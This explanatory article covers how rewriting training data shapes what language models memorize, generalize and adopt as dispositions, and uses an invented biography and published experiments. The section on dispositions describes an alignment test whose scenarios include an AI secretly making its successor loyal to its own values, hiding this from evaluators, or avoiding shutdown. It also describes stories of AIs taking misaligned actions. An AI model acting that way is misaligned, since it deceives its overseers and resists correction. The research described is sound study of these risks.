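# Rewriting training data to control what language models memorize and what they generalize

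## What models absorb from text, and what it means to rewrite the text

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of it, including web pages, books, scientific papers, and computer code. Rewriting training data means changing that collection before the model learns from it. Developers remove repeated passages, reword documents, turn them into questions and answers, or use another model to write new ones. Their aims include getting more out of a limited supply of good text, stopping a model from reproducing its sources word for word, teaching it particular facts, and influencing how it behaves. A change that helps with one of these aims may not help with another, and can work against it.

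### Predicting the next token

Training starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, digits or punctuation marks. All tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary size of 151,936 for Beam, a model whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) anyone can download. At each position in a document, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually follows, its loss at that position is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of text.

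Suppose a parish website carries this biography of an invented person:

> Odile Marrenby came to Hobart in 1974 and repaired church organs there for thirty years. In 1998 she told a parish that her own faulty valve had ruined its organ, and she rebuilt the instrument without charge. She has had epilepsy since childhood.

Before training on this text, a model might assign "Hobart" a probability of 0.001 after "Odile Marrenby came to", for a loss of about 6.9 in natural logarithms. Later in training it might assign the same word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.7. Several changes inside the model could explain that improvement. The parameters may now store this particular run of words, they may store the fact that Marrenby lived in Hobart in a form the model can use elsewhere, or the model may only have become better at predicting a city after "came to". The loss is the same in each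 case, so it takes separate tests to find out what the model has absorbed.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge, mixed corpus. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and the fully open models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) on up to 5.9 trillion. Midtraining then continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. For Olmo 3, this set was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, and notes that developers usually keep some general text in the mixture.

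Post-training turns the result into an assistant. It typically includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses; preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Researchers who cannot afford a pretraining run often start from a finished model. They may continue its next-token training on new documents (continued pretraining) or train it on a small, targeted dataset (fine-tuning).

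The training stage affects which kinds of rewriting make sense. Ettinger and colleagues saved question-and-answer data for stages after pretraining because there is seldom enough of it to matter among trillions of tokens, and because it changes benchmark scores so much that it can obscure the value of other sources.

### Wording, facts and dispositions

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), who built the *FictionalQA* dataset for experiments with made-up events, distinguish it from two looser kinds. In factual memorization, the model gives the content of a training passage in completely different words. In stylistic memorization, the output has the passage's formatting or pet phrases but different content. A model that answers "Hobart" when asked where Marrenby worked has memorized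 a fact. A model that describes an unrelated clockmaker in three sentences, the last about an illness, may have picked up only the style.

The standard test for copying is extraction. A researcher gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words that follow. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, list the usual settings as an opening of 50 to 500 tokens with 50 more to match, or 32 tokens of each. Marrenby's biography, at 43 words, is probably a little short even for the smaller setting. Most tests give the model one attempt, in which it always picks the most probable next token. Hayes and colleagues object that this misses copies. If the right token ranks second at just one position, the attempt fails, but a user who samples several answers may still get the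 whole passage. They propose measuring the probability q that one random attempt reproduces the text. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A passage with q of 1 per cent has an even chance of appearing within 69 attempts, though the one-attempt test may well record it as not memorized.

Testing factual recall requires questions worded differently from the training text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ask about facts that appeared in training only inside documents. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, vary how much of a biography the question includes, from everything that precedes the missing detail down to the person's name alone. A model that needs the full lead-in may be reciting, so a correct answer from the name alone is better evidence that it has learned the fact. Even that answer could be a guess. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in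 *SoK*, point out that a model can guess a person's nationality from the name, and that the clean comparison is with a model trained on the same data minus the record in question. Using invented people and events makes lucky guesses less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty or a stated preference. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests for dispositions with 4,174 scenarios, each offering one action that fits the developers' intentions (aligned) and one that doesn't (misaligned). In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned action always offers something useful to a system with its own aims, such as more resources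 or avoiding shutdown. Answers can change with the phrasing and the order of the options, so Tice and colleagues ask each question in eight formats and average the results. The score is the share of misaligned choices. It measures what the model predicts an AI assistant would do in a scenario described in a single written question, which may differ from what the model does in a long task with real tools.

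A test inspired by Marrenby would leave out organs, because a question about valves would risk measuring recall of her story. It might instead describe an unnoticed error in the model's own work and offer a choice between reporting it and keeping quiet.

Hartmann and colleagues give a longer list of what models memorize, which also includes ideas and algorithms, writing styles, and statistical properties of the training set. Their closest category to dispositions is "alignment goals", which they trace to the human-written examples and ratings used in post-training. Tice and colleagues ask whether pretraining text matters too.

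A model can absorb the same text in more than one of these ways. A model that can recite the biography may also answer questions about it. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains why memorization and generalization are less opposed than classical learning theory held. For example, a model that stores the penguin as an exception can keep a cleaner general rule about birds.

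### Five ways to rewrite a text

**Deduplicating** removes repeated text and keeps one copy. Suppose forty genealogy sites have pasted in the Marrenby biography. Matching whole documents exactly catches the identical pages. A looser comparison catches near-duplicates, which differ by a few words or a footer, and a search for repeated strings can find long passages inside otherwise different pages. Ettinger and colleagues ran all three steps in that order and reduced their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Deduplicating is meant to waste less training on repeats and give the model fewer chances to memorize any one passage. The surviving biography keeps its wording and its facts. The model may still see the same text more than once after deduplication. The Olmo 3 recipe later repeats its highest-rated web text up to seven times, and Beam's pretraining made 1.73 passes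 over its data on average.

**Paraphrasing** rewords a passage and aims to keep its content. A rewriting model, the one that produces the new version, might return this:

> Odile Marrenby moved to Hobart in 1974 and spent three decades repairing its church organs. In 1998 she admitted that one of her own valves had failed and wrecked a parish organ, and she restored the instrument for free. She has had epilepsy since she was a girl.

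If the paraphrase replaces the original, the model never sees the original sentences and has less opportunity to copy them. If the paraphrase is added alongside the original and several other versions, developers hope the model will learn the facts that all the versions share. Developers also paraphrase to improve messy web pages. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, prompted a model to rewrite such pages in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's. Small errors in a paraphrase can matter a good deal. If the rewriting model had changed "one of her own valves" to "a valve", the text would read just as well but would no longer contain Marrenby's confession.

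**Changing the format** reorganises the content. The prompts in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) turn a document into a list of frequently asked questions, a table, a tutorial or a mathematical word problem. The biography might become questions and answers such as "Where did Odile Marrenby repair organs? In Hobart, for thirty years" and "Why did she rebuild a parish organ for free? Her own faulty valve had ruined it." The aim is to train the model on a fact in the form in which people will later ask for it. Some formats suit a source badly. A word problem could ask how many years after arriving in Hobart she made her admission (24) and omit nearly everything else. Format is also much easier to check than content. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) sorts the lines of such rewrites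 into prose, lists, tables, headers and code, with the caveat that this measures surface form and not faithfulness to the source.

**Generating new documents** means writing text that goes beyond any single source, in the hope of supplying knowledge or examples of behaviour that existing text lacks. Kang and colleagues treat this as a separate method from rephrasing. They took keywords from web pages and prompted a model to write textbook chapters on those topics. Given "Hobart" and "organ repair", the model might write a chapter on how organ valves work, with exercises and no mention of Marrenby. The information then comes from the model, so there is no original to check it against. A developer who wants to teach particular facts can instead supply a fact sheet and request a newspaper profile, an encyclopedia entry and a blog post based on it. Developers can also request stories to influence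 a model's conduct. Tice and colleagues generated documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and take the aligned or the misaligned action. A counterpart to Marrenby's confession would be a story in which an AI system reports a fault in its own repair work.

**Adding context** puts text around the passage but leaves the passage itself unchanged, so the model can still copy it word for word. A sentence before the biography could explain that Marrenby thought a repairer owes her clients the truth about her own mistakes. The aim is for the model to learn a general habit of candour rather than a piece of trivia about valves. Context can also show how to treat a text. Hartmann and colleagues describe the risk that a model will repeat information without its setting, for instance by presenting an ironic remark as a sincere opinion. A note marking the irony is one possible remedy.

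### Filtering

Filtering deletes text without replacing it. Unlike deduplication, which leaves a copy of whatever it finds, a filter that works leaves none. Developers filter out spam, low-quality pages, dangerous material and personal data. For their collection of academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues removed documents that tied medical, biographical or similar details to a named individual, unless that type of document was meant for the public. That rule would remove a hospital letter about Marrenby's epilepsy but might keep a published parish newsletter.

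Scrubbing, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, falls somewhere between deletion and rewriting. It cuts or masks the sensitive words and keeps the rest of the document. Deleting the whole biography protects Marrenby's medical history but also removes everything else in it, including the confession that a developer interested in honesty might want to keep. Rewriting could allow a finer choice, provided that the new text contains what the developer meant to keep and omits the rest.

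### Copyright, privacy and safety

Copyright protects the expression of facts, not the facts themselves, as Hartmann and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both note. Anyone may report that Marrenby repaired organs in Hobart, but her biographer may object if someone copies the biography's sentences. Verbatim copying is therefore the clearest copyright risk, and the one that deduplication and paraphrasing address most directly. Other copyright risks remain, because a translation, or a retelling of a novel with the same characters, can infringe without sharing a sentence with the original. Lawyers also dispute whether a model's parameters are themselves a copy.

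Privacy is different because the fact alone can do the harm. The link between Marrenby's name and her epilepsy exposes her, however it is worded. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data, and rephrasing the data does not make it any less personal. A faithful paraphrase therefore does not solve the problem, and five would make it worse if varied wording helps a model learn facts, as its advocates hope.

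Safety depends heavily on dispositions. A model could still deceive its users even if it copied nothing and revealed no private facts. Tice and colleagues use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that descriptions of badly behaved AI in the training data make the model behave badly. An extraction test would not detect this, because the influence could come from millions of documents that the model cannot recite.

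## Theory: why repetition favours copying and variation favours facts

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data contains many rare kinds of example, a model has to memorize particular examples to predict well. This makes copyright and privacy problems harder to manage. The proof concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to an input. A language model is a classifier in this sense, since its input is the text so far and the label is the next token.

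### Why an accurate learner stores rare examples

Image classifiers often label 95 to 100 per cent of their training images correctly but only 50 to 80 per cent of new ones. They must have stored many labels that they could not have worked out. Classical theory treats this as a fault that good training should remove. Feldman attributes it to the long tail in real data, where a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare.

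He models data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Suppose nothing else in the data reveals the label of such a singleton, so the learner must either store it or guess. If the subpopulation makes up about one in n of all examples, storing the label lowers the overall error by about 1/n. If it is an outlier that makes up only one in n², storing the label barely lowers the error. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it can get the benefit of the useful singletons only by storing the outliers as well.

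The theorem puts a price on not doing so. For any learning algorithm,

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. In words, τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. In a two-class problem, a learner that guesses on the singletons adds 4 percentage points to a best achievable error of 8.5 per cent.

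The result depends on the learner not knowing the subpopulations' frequencies in advance, and on a fair share of the data coming from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If every subpopulation were either common or extremely rare, ignoring the singletons would barely increase the error. The result also requires that memorizing one example helps the learner predict others from the same subpopulation.

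A test in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits the argument. It used a photograph collection in which some classes deliberately have few training images, and a penalty that stops the model from memorizing. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while results on larger classes improved only in some cases. A penalty this strong may also hurt rare classes in other ways, and the test is not direct evidence about text.

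If a corpus says only once, in a biography, that Odile Marrenby worked in Hobart, a model that can answer where she worked must have stored that fact. Rewriting the biography can change how the model stores the fact, but the model still has to store it. Deduplication even creates texts that appear only once, since it reduces forty pasted copies to one.

### Storing details that don't matter

Under Feldman's theorem, the model must store the label, "Hobart", but need not store the sentence around it. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, in which the model must also store details irrelevant to the task.

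In one of their problems, each example is a list of d yes-or-no features and belongs to a cluster. A small set of features has the same values in every member of the cluster, and the rest are coin flips. A learner that has seen only one member can't tell which features are shared, so to recognise the next member reliably it has to keep information about nearly all the features, and most of that information is noise. Another problem is a simplified version of language modelling. Each source has its own random string of bits. The learner sees one slightly corrupted opening of the string and must then predict the next bit after another opening, which may stop anywhere. To do this, it has to keep almost every bit it saw, including the corrupted ones.

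Brown and colleagues express the result as I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd), where X is the training set, M is the trained model and P is the true distribution behind the data. The left side is the information that the model reveals about this particular training set to someone who already knows P. It grows in proportion to nd, the size of the whole dataset in bits.

The assumptions are strong. The learner must have close to the best possible accuracy. The subpopulations are independent, so learning about one doesn't help with another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language. They also match the number of subpopulations to the size of the dataset. With n equally common subpopulations and n examples, about 37 per cent of the subpopulations appear exactly once; with enough further examples, probably none do.

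The theorem also does not show that anyone can get the stored details out. Brown and colleagues recovered over 97 per cent of the singletons' bits from simple classifiers trained on artificial clusters, but they left open whether efficient recovery is possible in general. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) add in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that results like Feldman's show that a model holds some information but not what that information is, and that extraction in Brown and colleagues' setting requires prior knowledge of how the data is distributed. So neither theorem implies that a model given the first line of Marrenby's biography will recite the rest.

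### How further examples reduce the burden

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyses what happens when the learner sees several examples from the same cluster. For Gaussian clusters, the irrelevant information that an accurate model must hold falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples from that cluster. In the coin-flip problem it falls as d/2²ⁿ, so each further example cuts it to about a quarter, as long as n is small compared with log d. It falls because a random feature may match in two examples by chance but seldom keeps matching as more are added.

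Twenty paraphrases of the biography keep "Hobart" and "1974" but change the verbs around them, whereas twenty exact copies give the model no way to separate the facts from their wording. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover paraphrases, because it requires independent examples, and rewordings of one source share whatever the rewriting model left unchanged. If the source has the wrong year, all twenty probably will. If all twenty mention Marrenby's epilepsy, that looks like part of the signal too. A developer who paraphrases is therefore also choosing, perhaps unintentionally, which details the model will treat as signal.

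### Capacity in bits per parameter

A language model can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by treating loss as a code length. If a model gives a token probability p, a compression program can use that prediction to encode the token in about −log₂ p bits, so a passage the model has stored can be encoded in fewer bits. Some of the saving may come from general skill, as when a model completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" by doing the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the saving beyond what a reference model achieves, and call it unintended memorization. For ordinary text, the reference is a model trained on much more data.

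One experiment removed generalization altogether by training small GPT-style models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings, where nothing in one string helps to predict another. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, giving 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As the dataset grew, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

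They then repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. Once the data exceeded the models' capacity, memorization of individual examples fell and prediction of new text improved. On the largest datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If 3.6 bits per parameter held at that size, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the raw text. Most passages can't be stored whole, so it matters which ones a model stores and why.

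Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people with attributes such as birth date, university and employer, containing about 47.6 bits per person. They counted only the information in the names and attributes, not in the surrounding sentences. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 appearances. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could use the facts to answer questions.

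Storing the wording of these biographies also uses model capacity. With 50 sentence templates for each of six attributes, and the sentences in any order, there are 50⁶ × 6! ways to write one person's biography, so specifying one takes about 43 bits, nearly as many as the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed wording, fact capacity fell slightly, which they attributed to the model using capacity on sentence structure. The biography experiments in the next section show that fixed wording has a much larger effect on whether a model can answer questions. Irrelevant text reduced capacity more, with a twentyfold drop for the useful facts at 100 exposures when there were seven junk tokens for every useful one. Putting a marker similar to a website's name before the useful text reduced the loss to twofold.

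The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits measure different things. Morris and colleagues measure how much raw sequence a model can hold by counting every token of meaningless strings. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, although the model must also learn English sentences and the link between a name and an attribute from the same text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) merges the two figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits and presents the higher as a refinement of the lower. But a developer can't work out how much room is left for copying by subtracting one from the other.

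Estimates of capacity vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on bare triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with up to 40,000 exposures each, and found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. They dispute the usual view that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. In their tests, the width of the network (the length of the vectors it computes with) needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their models also keep a table with one vector for every entity, and in the largest test this table held 99 per cent of the parameters. Facts that follow a rule, such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's",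 needed less width than random facts, so a model can save space by learning a pattern.

### Twenty copies or twenty paraphrases

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's loss on a passage about Marrenby is initially 100 bits, with 10 from the fact that the city was Hobart (a probability of about 0.001) and 90 from the choice and order of the other words. The passage appears 20 times in one pass through the data, either as exact copies or as paraphrases that share only the fact. Whatever the model stores from the first appearance can reduce its loss on the other 19.

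| What the model stores | Room taken | Loss saved, 20 exact copies | Loss saved, 20 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full wording of the first version | 100 bits | 1,900 bits | 0 bits |
| The fact, in a form that works in any wording | 10 bits | 190 bits | 190 bits |

With exact copies, storing a bit of either the fact or the wording reduces the loss by 19 bits, and the wording contains nine times as many bits as the fact. A model that has stored the wording also predicts "Hobart" correctly each time. Storing the fact in a more flexible form would not reduce the loss further, so training does little to encourage it. With paraphrases, only storing the fact reduces the loss.

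Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch, without drawing up a budget like this. But *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes theoretical work by Saxe and Sodhani that points to a similar conclusion. In their account, whatever helps with many examples receives more frequent and more consistent updates, so it tends to be learned faster. Twenty paraphrases reinforce the link between Marrenby and Hobart twenty times, but each wording only once.

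Real paraphrases can share wording as well as facts. The two versions of the biography given earlier both contain "to Hobart in 1974 and" and "She has had epilepsy since", and a model gains from storing such strings whenever another version repeats them. Repeated passes over the same paraphrases also make copying worthwhile again. If the model goes through the same 20 paraphrases five times, storing all their wordings takes 1,800 bits and saves 7,200. Storing the fact still saves far more per bit, with 990 bits saved for 10 stored, but a model with spare capacity can reduce its loss by storing both.

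### Thresholds and dispositions

The theory predicts a tendency, but not how many copies it takes before a model starts to recite a passage, or how many paraphrases will reliably teach it a fact. Feldman's formula requires a list of subpopulation frequencies, which nobody has for the web, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, filling a model to capacity took 1,000 exposures, but a model with plenty of room may learn a single fact from far fewer. The missing numbers can only come from measurements on real corpora, including measurements of models retrained on deduplicated data.

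Dispositions such as honesty fit the theory even less well, because the theorems score a learner on a correct label or a correct next symbol. The argument does extend by analogy. If a hundred different stories all include someone admitting a mistake, training should favour that shared admission over the details of any one story. But the stories may also share a moralising tone or a happy ending, and learning those would lower the loss too. A model could also become very good at predicting that fictional characters will confess and still not admit its own mistakes.

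## Small experiments with invented facts

Researchers invent people and events so that they know every sentence about them in the training data. They can then change the wording, order or number of repetitions of those sentences while keeping everything else the same. With real facts, it is harder to tell how a model learned an answer. A model that can answer where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography, or from a quiz site that had the same question and answer. Deleting the question from the training data wouldn't rule out the second possibility, because a French or misspelled version could remain.

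### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 2023, before their work on capacity. In Part 3.1 of their *Physics of Language Models* series, they generated the same kind of templated biographies for 100,000 invented people, with one sentence for each of six attributes. In the basic version, each person had a single biography, and the sentences always came in the same order.

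They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on only these biographies, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning teaches the model the question format, but the answers about the second half can come only from the biographies.

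The model had learned its biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second half. It did best on birth dates (33 per cent), which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes, even though it had about 6,800 parameters per person, which is plenty by the capacity estimates in the previous section.

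Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and repeated the test:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wordings and random orders | 96.6% |

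Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Paraphrases often keep the original order. The sample paraphrase of Odile Marrenby's biography, for example, still goes from Hobart to the faulty valve to the epilepsy. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest prompting the rewriting model to shuffle sentences. They add that a small model is enough, because rewriting doesn't require prior knowledge of the facts.

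To find out why variety helped, they used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from the numbers a model computes at one point in a text, while the model itself stays almost entirely frozen. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was correct about 2 per cent of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The person's name alone didn't lead to the answer, and the model had apparently learned something like "the person with this birthday, from this city, who studied this subject at this university, works at Meta".

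In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before any appeared in the text. A probe can show that information is available at some point in the text, but not that the model uses it there. However, across many versions of the data, the models whose attributes a probe could read from the name alone were also the ones that answered questions well, which makes the explanation plausible.

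Mixing the questions into pretraining also worked. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on all the biographies together with questions about half the people, and it correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. However, questions made up 80 per cent of the entries in that mixture, while 2 per cent of Llama's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

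In later work, Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results with 20 million people and a 1-billion-parameter model. Other researchers have adopted the design. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies with varied templates and shuffled sentences, and *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) trains a 50-million-parameter model on five orderings of each person's facts. Both measure how well the model fills in attributes inside biography sentences, which is an easier test than answering a question.

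### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained only on paraphrases that put the name first does much worse when a prompt gives the description first. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and paraphrased each fact 30 times without changing that order. They then tested the model with new wordings in both directions.

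For facts with the name first, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right description 50.0 per cent of the time when prompted with the name. When prompted with the description, it never gave the right name, and it assigned that name no more probability than a random one. For facts with the description first, it scored 96.7 per cent in the trained direction and 0.1 per cent in reverse. Part of the difference between 50.0 and 96.7 per cent arises because a name is easier to match exactly than a long description.

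Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, a Llama model and a dataset of 40,000 examples. They also added facts about other celebrities in both orders, hoping the model would pick up the general pattern. None of this helped. Yet a model could easily reverse a fact given in its prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores, not in a general inability to follow the logic. They suggest that learning to predict the description after "Daphne Barrington" changes what the model computes when it reads her name. That training step doesn't require it to produce her name after reading about the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) supports this with a theorem. Under its assumptions, training on forward facts alone gives the right answer to a reversed question no advantage over the wrong ones.

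*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a statement that follows from the original. For example, if Marrenby repaired organs in Hobart, "Who repaired organs in Hobart?" may have several right answers. The experiment avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit only one person.

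Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning test, because they couldn't see GPT-4's training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of tokens don't remove the problem, because so many facts are rare. They address it by rewriting the training data. The model trains on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. They report far better results on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation.

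Changing the training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, against 0 per cent for Llama. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. But training a model to fill gaps doesn't guarantee that it can retrieve facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model of this type on their biographies, and it still did poorly on attributes made of several closely linked words, such as a city and its state. A developer who keeps ordinary next-token training can instead write important facts in both directions.

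### Invented events in web-like documents

Sentences built from templates don't look much like web text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues built FictionalQA to combine realistic text with facts that no model could have been trained on. They prompted GPT-4o to invent 100 events, telling it to avoid science-fiction themes such as time travel. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured fact sheet of people, places, dates and causes, and 15 documents based on that sheet: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It also wrote five questions per document. The researchers removed duplicate questions and any that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which cut the total from 7,500 to 3,036.

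They continued training finished Llama and Gemma models of up to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent ordinary web text. To separate different kinds of learning, they held out different parts of the fiction:

- In the document split, they held out one document in each style for every event, so the model still read about every event in every style.
- In the style split, they held out all the news articles or all the blog posts.
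- In the event split, they held out everything about a third of the events.
- In the fact-sheet split, they trained on the sheets for two-thirds of the events and used no documents.

With enough passes, the models learned to recite the last 50 tokens of their training documents exactly. But the loss on held-out documents fell before it rose, so for a while the models were learning something that carried over to new text. Most of the later tests stop at about 500 training steps, before the strongest models could recite every ending.

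On multiple-choice questions, models learned most from the document and style splits, less from the event split, and least from the fact sheets, even though they had nearly memorized the fact sheets by then. They could store a clean list of facts more easily than they could use it. This fits the biography results, but repetition may also explain it. Each training step used 128 sequences, about six of them fiction. If each document filled one sequence, 500 steps would cover the document split's 1,000 documents about three times and the roughly 66 fact sheets nearly fifty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of variety from that of the smaller dataset.

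The same problem affects the observation about higher mixing rates. When fiction made up 50 or 100 per cent of the training text, the models appeared to go straight to verbatim copying, with no period of improvement on held-out documents. A higher rate means less ordinary text in each step and many more passes over the fiction in the same number of steps. Either could explain the result, and these preliminary runs don't establish a threshold.

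The event split raises a more basic doubt about what the models learned. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 per cent on questions about events in the training set, and almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 per cent, on questions about events absent from it. One held-out question asked who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options were "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards. Knowing that the answer to a "who" question is usually a person's name would be enough to make that change.

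Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the models did learn something from the fiction. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned general patterns in the invented documents, though individual facts may account for the small extra gain on trained events. They also suspect that the documents overlap more across events than they intended. FictionalQA therefore shows that better scores after training on varied documents may have little to do with the facts in them, a problem that only the held-out events revealed.

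### Memorizing first, generalizing later

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that rote learning can be a good first step in teaching facts, although the experiments so far suggest that it is a poor way to teach them. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations: a book's author, a place's capital, a work's genre, and a person's mother and university. In the first phase, the model memorized each fact as two names with a meaningless token between them, such as "Gene Finley [token] Cody Ross". Each relation had its own token. In the second phase, they fine-tuned the model on some of the same facts in ordinary language, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

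After 20 passes of the first phase, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. One second-phase pass over 50 facts per relation, in a single wording, raised this to 76 per cent on wordings it had not seen. With all 100 facts and ten wordings, it reached 95 per cent. For the author relation, eight passes over just one fact in one wording raised accuracy to about 75 per cent. More memorization in the first phase led to better results in the second. When the second phase used 50 author facts in one wording, accuracy on new wordings was 35 per cent after three first-phase passes, 89 per cent after six and 98 per cent after ten. Wu and colleagues found large gains after the second phase in all eight models they tested, which came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

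They also compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts. With one wording, ordinary fine-tuning reached at most 55 per cent, against 79 per cent for the two-phase method. With ten wordings, it reached 91 per cent, against 95. So the method has its biggest advantage when there are few wordings. It can also reduce the amount of training text needed. A two-phase run with ten wordings reached 89 per cent using about half as many tokens as the ordinary run that reached 91.

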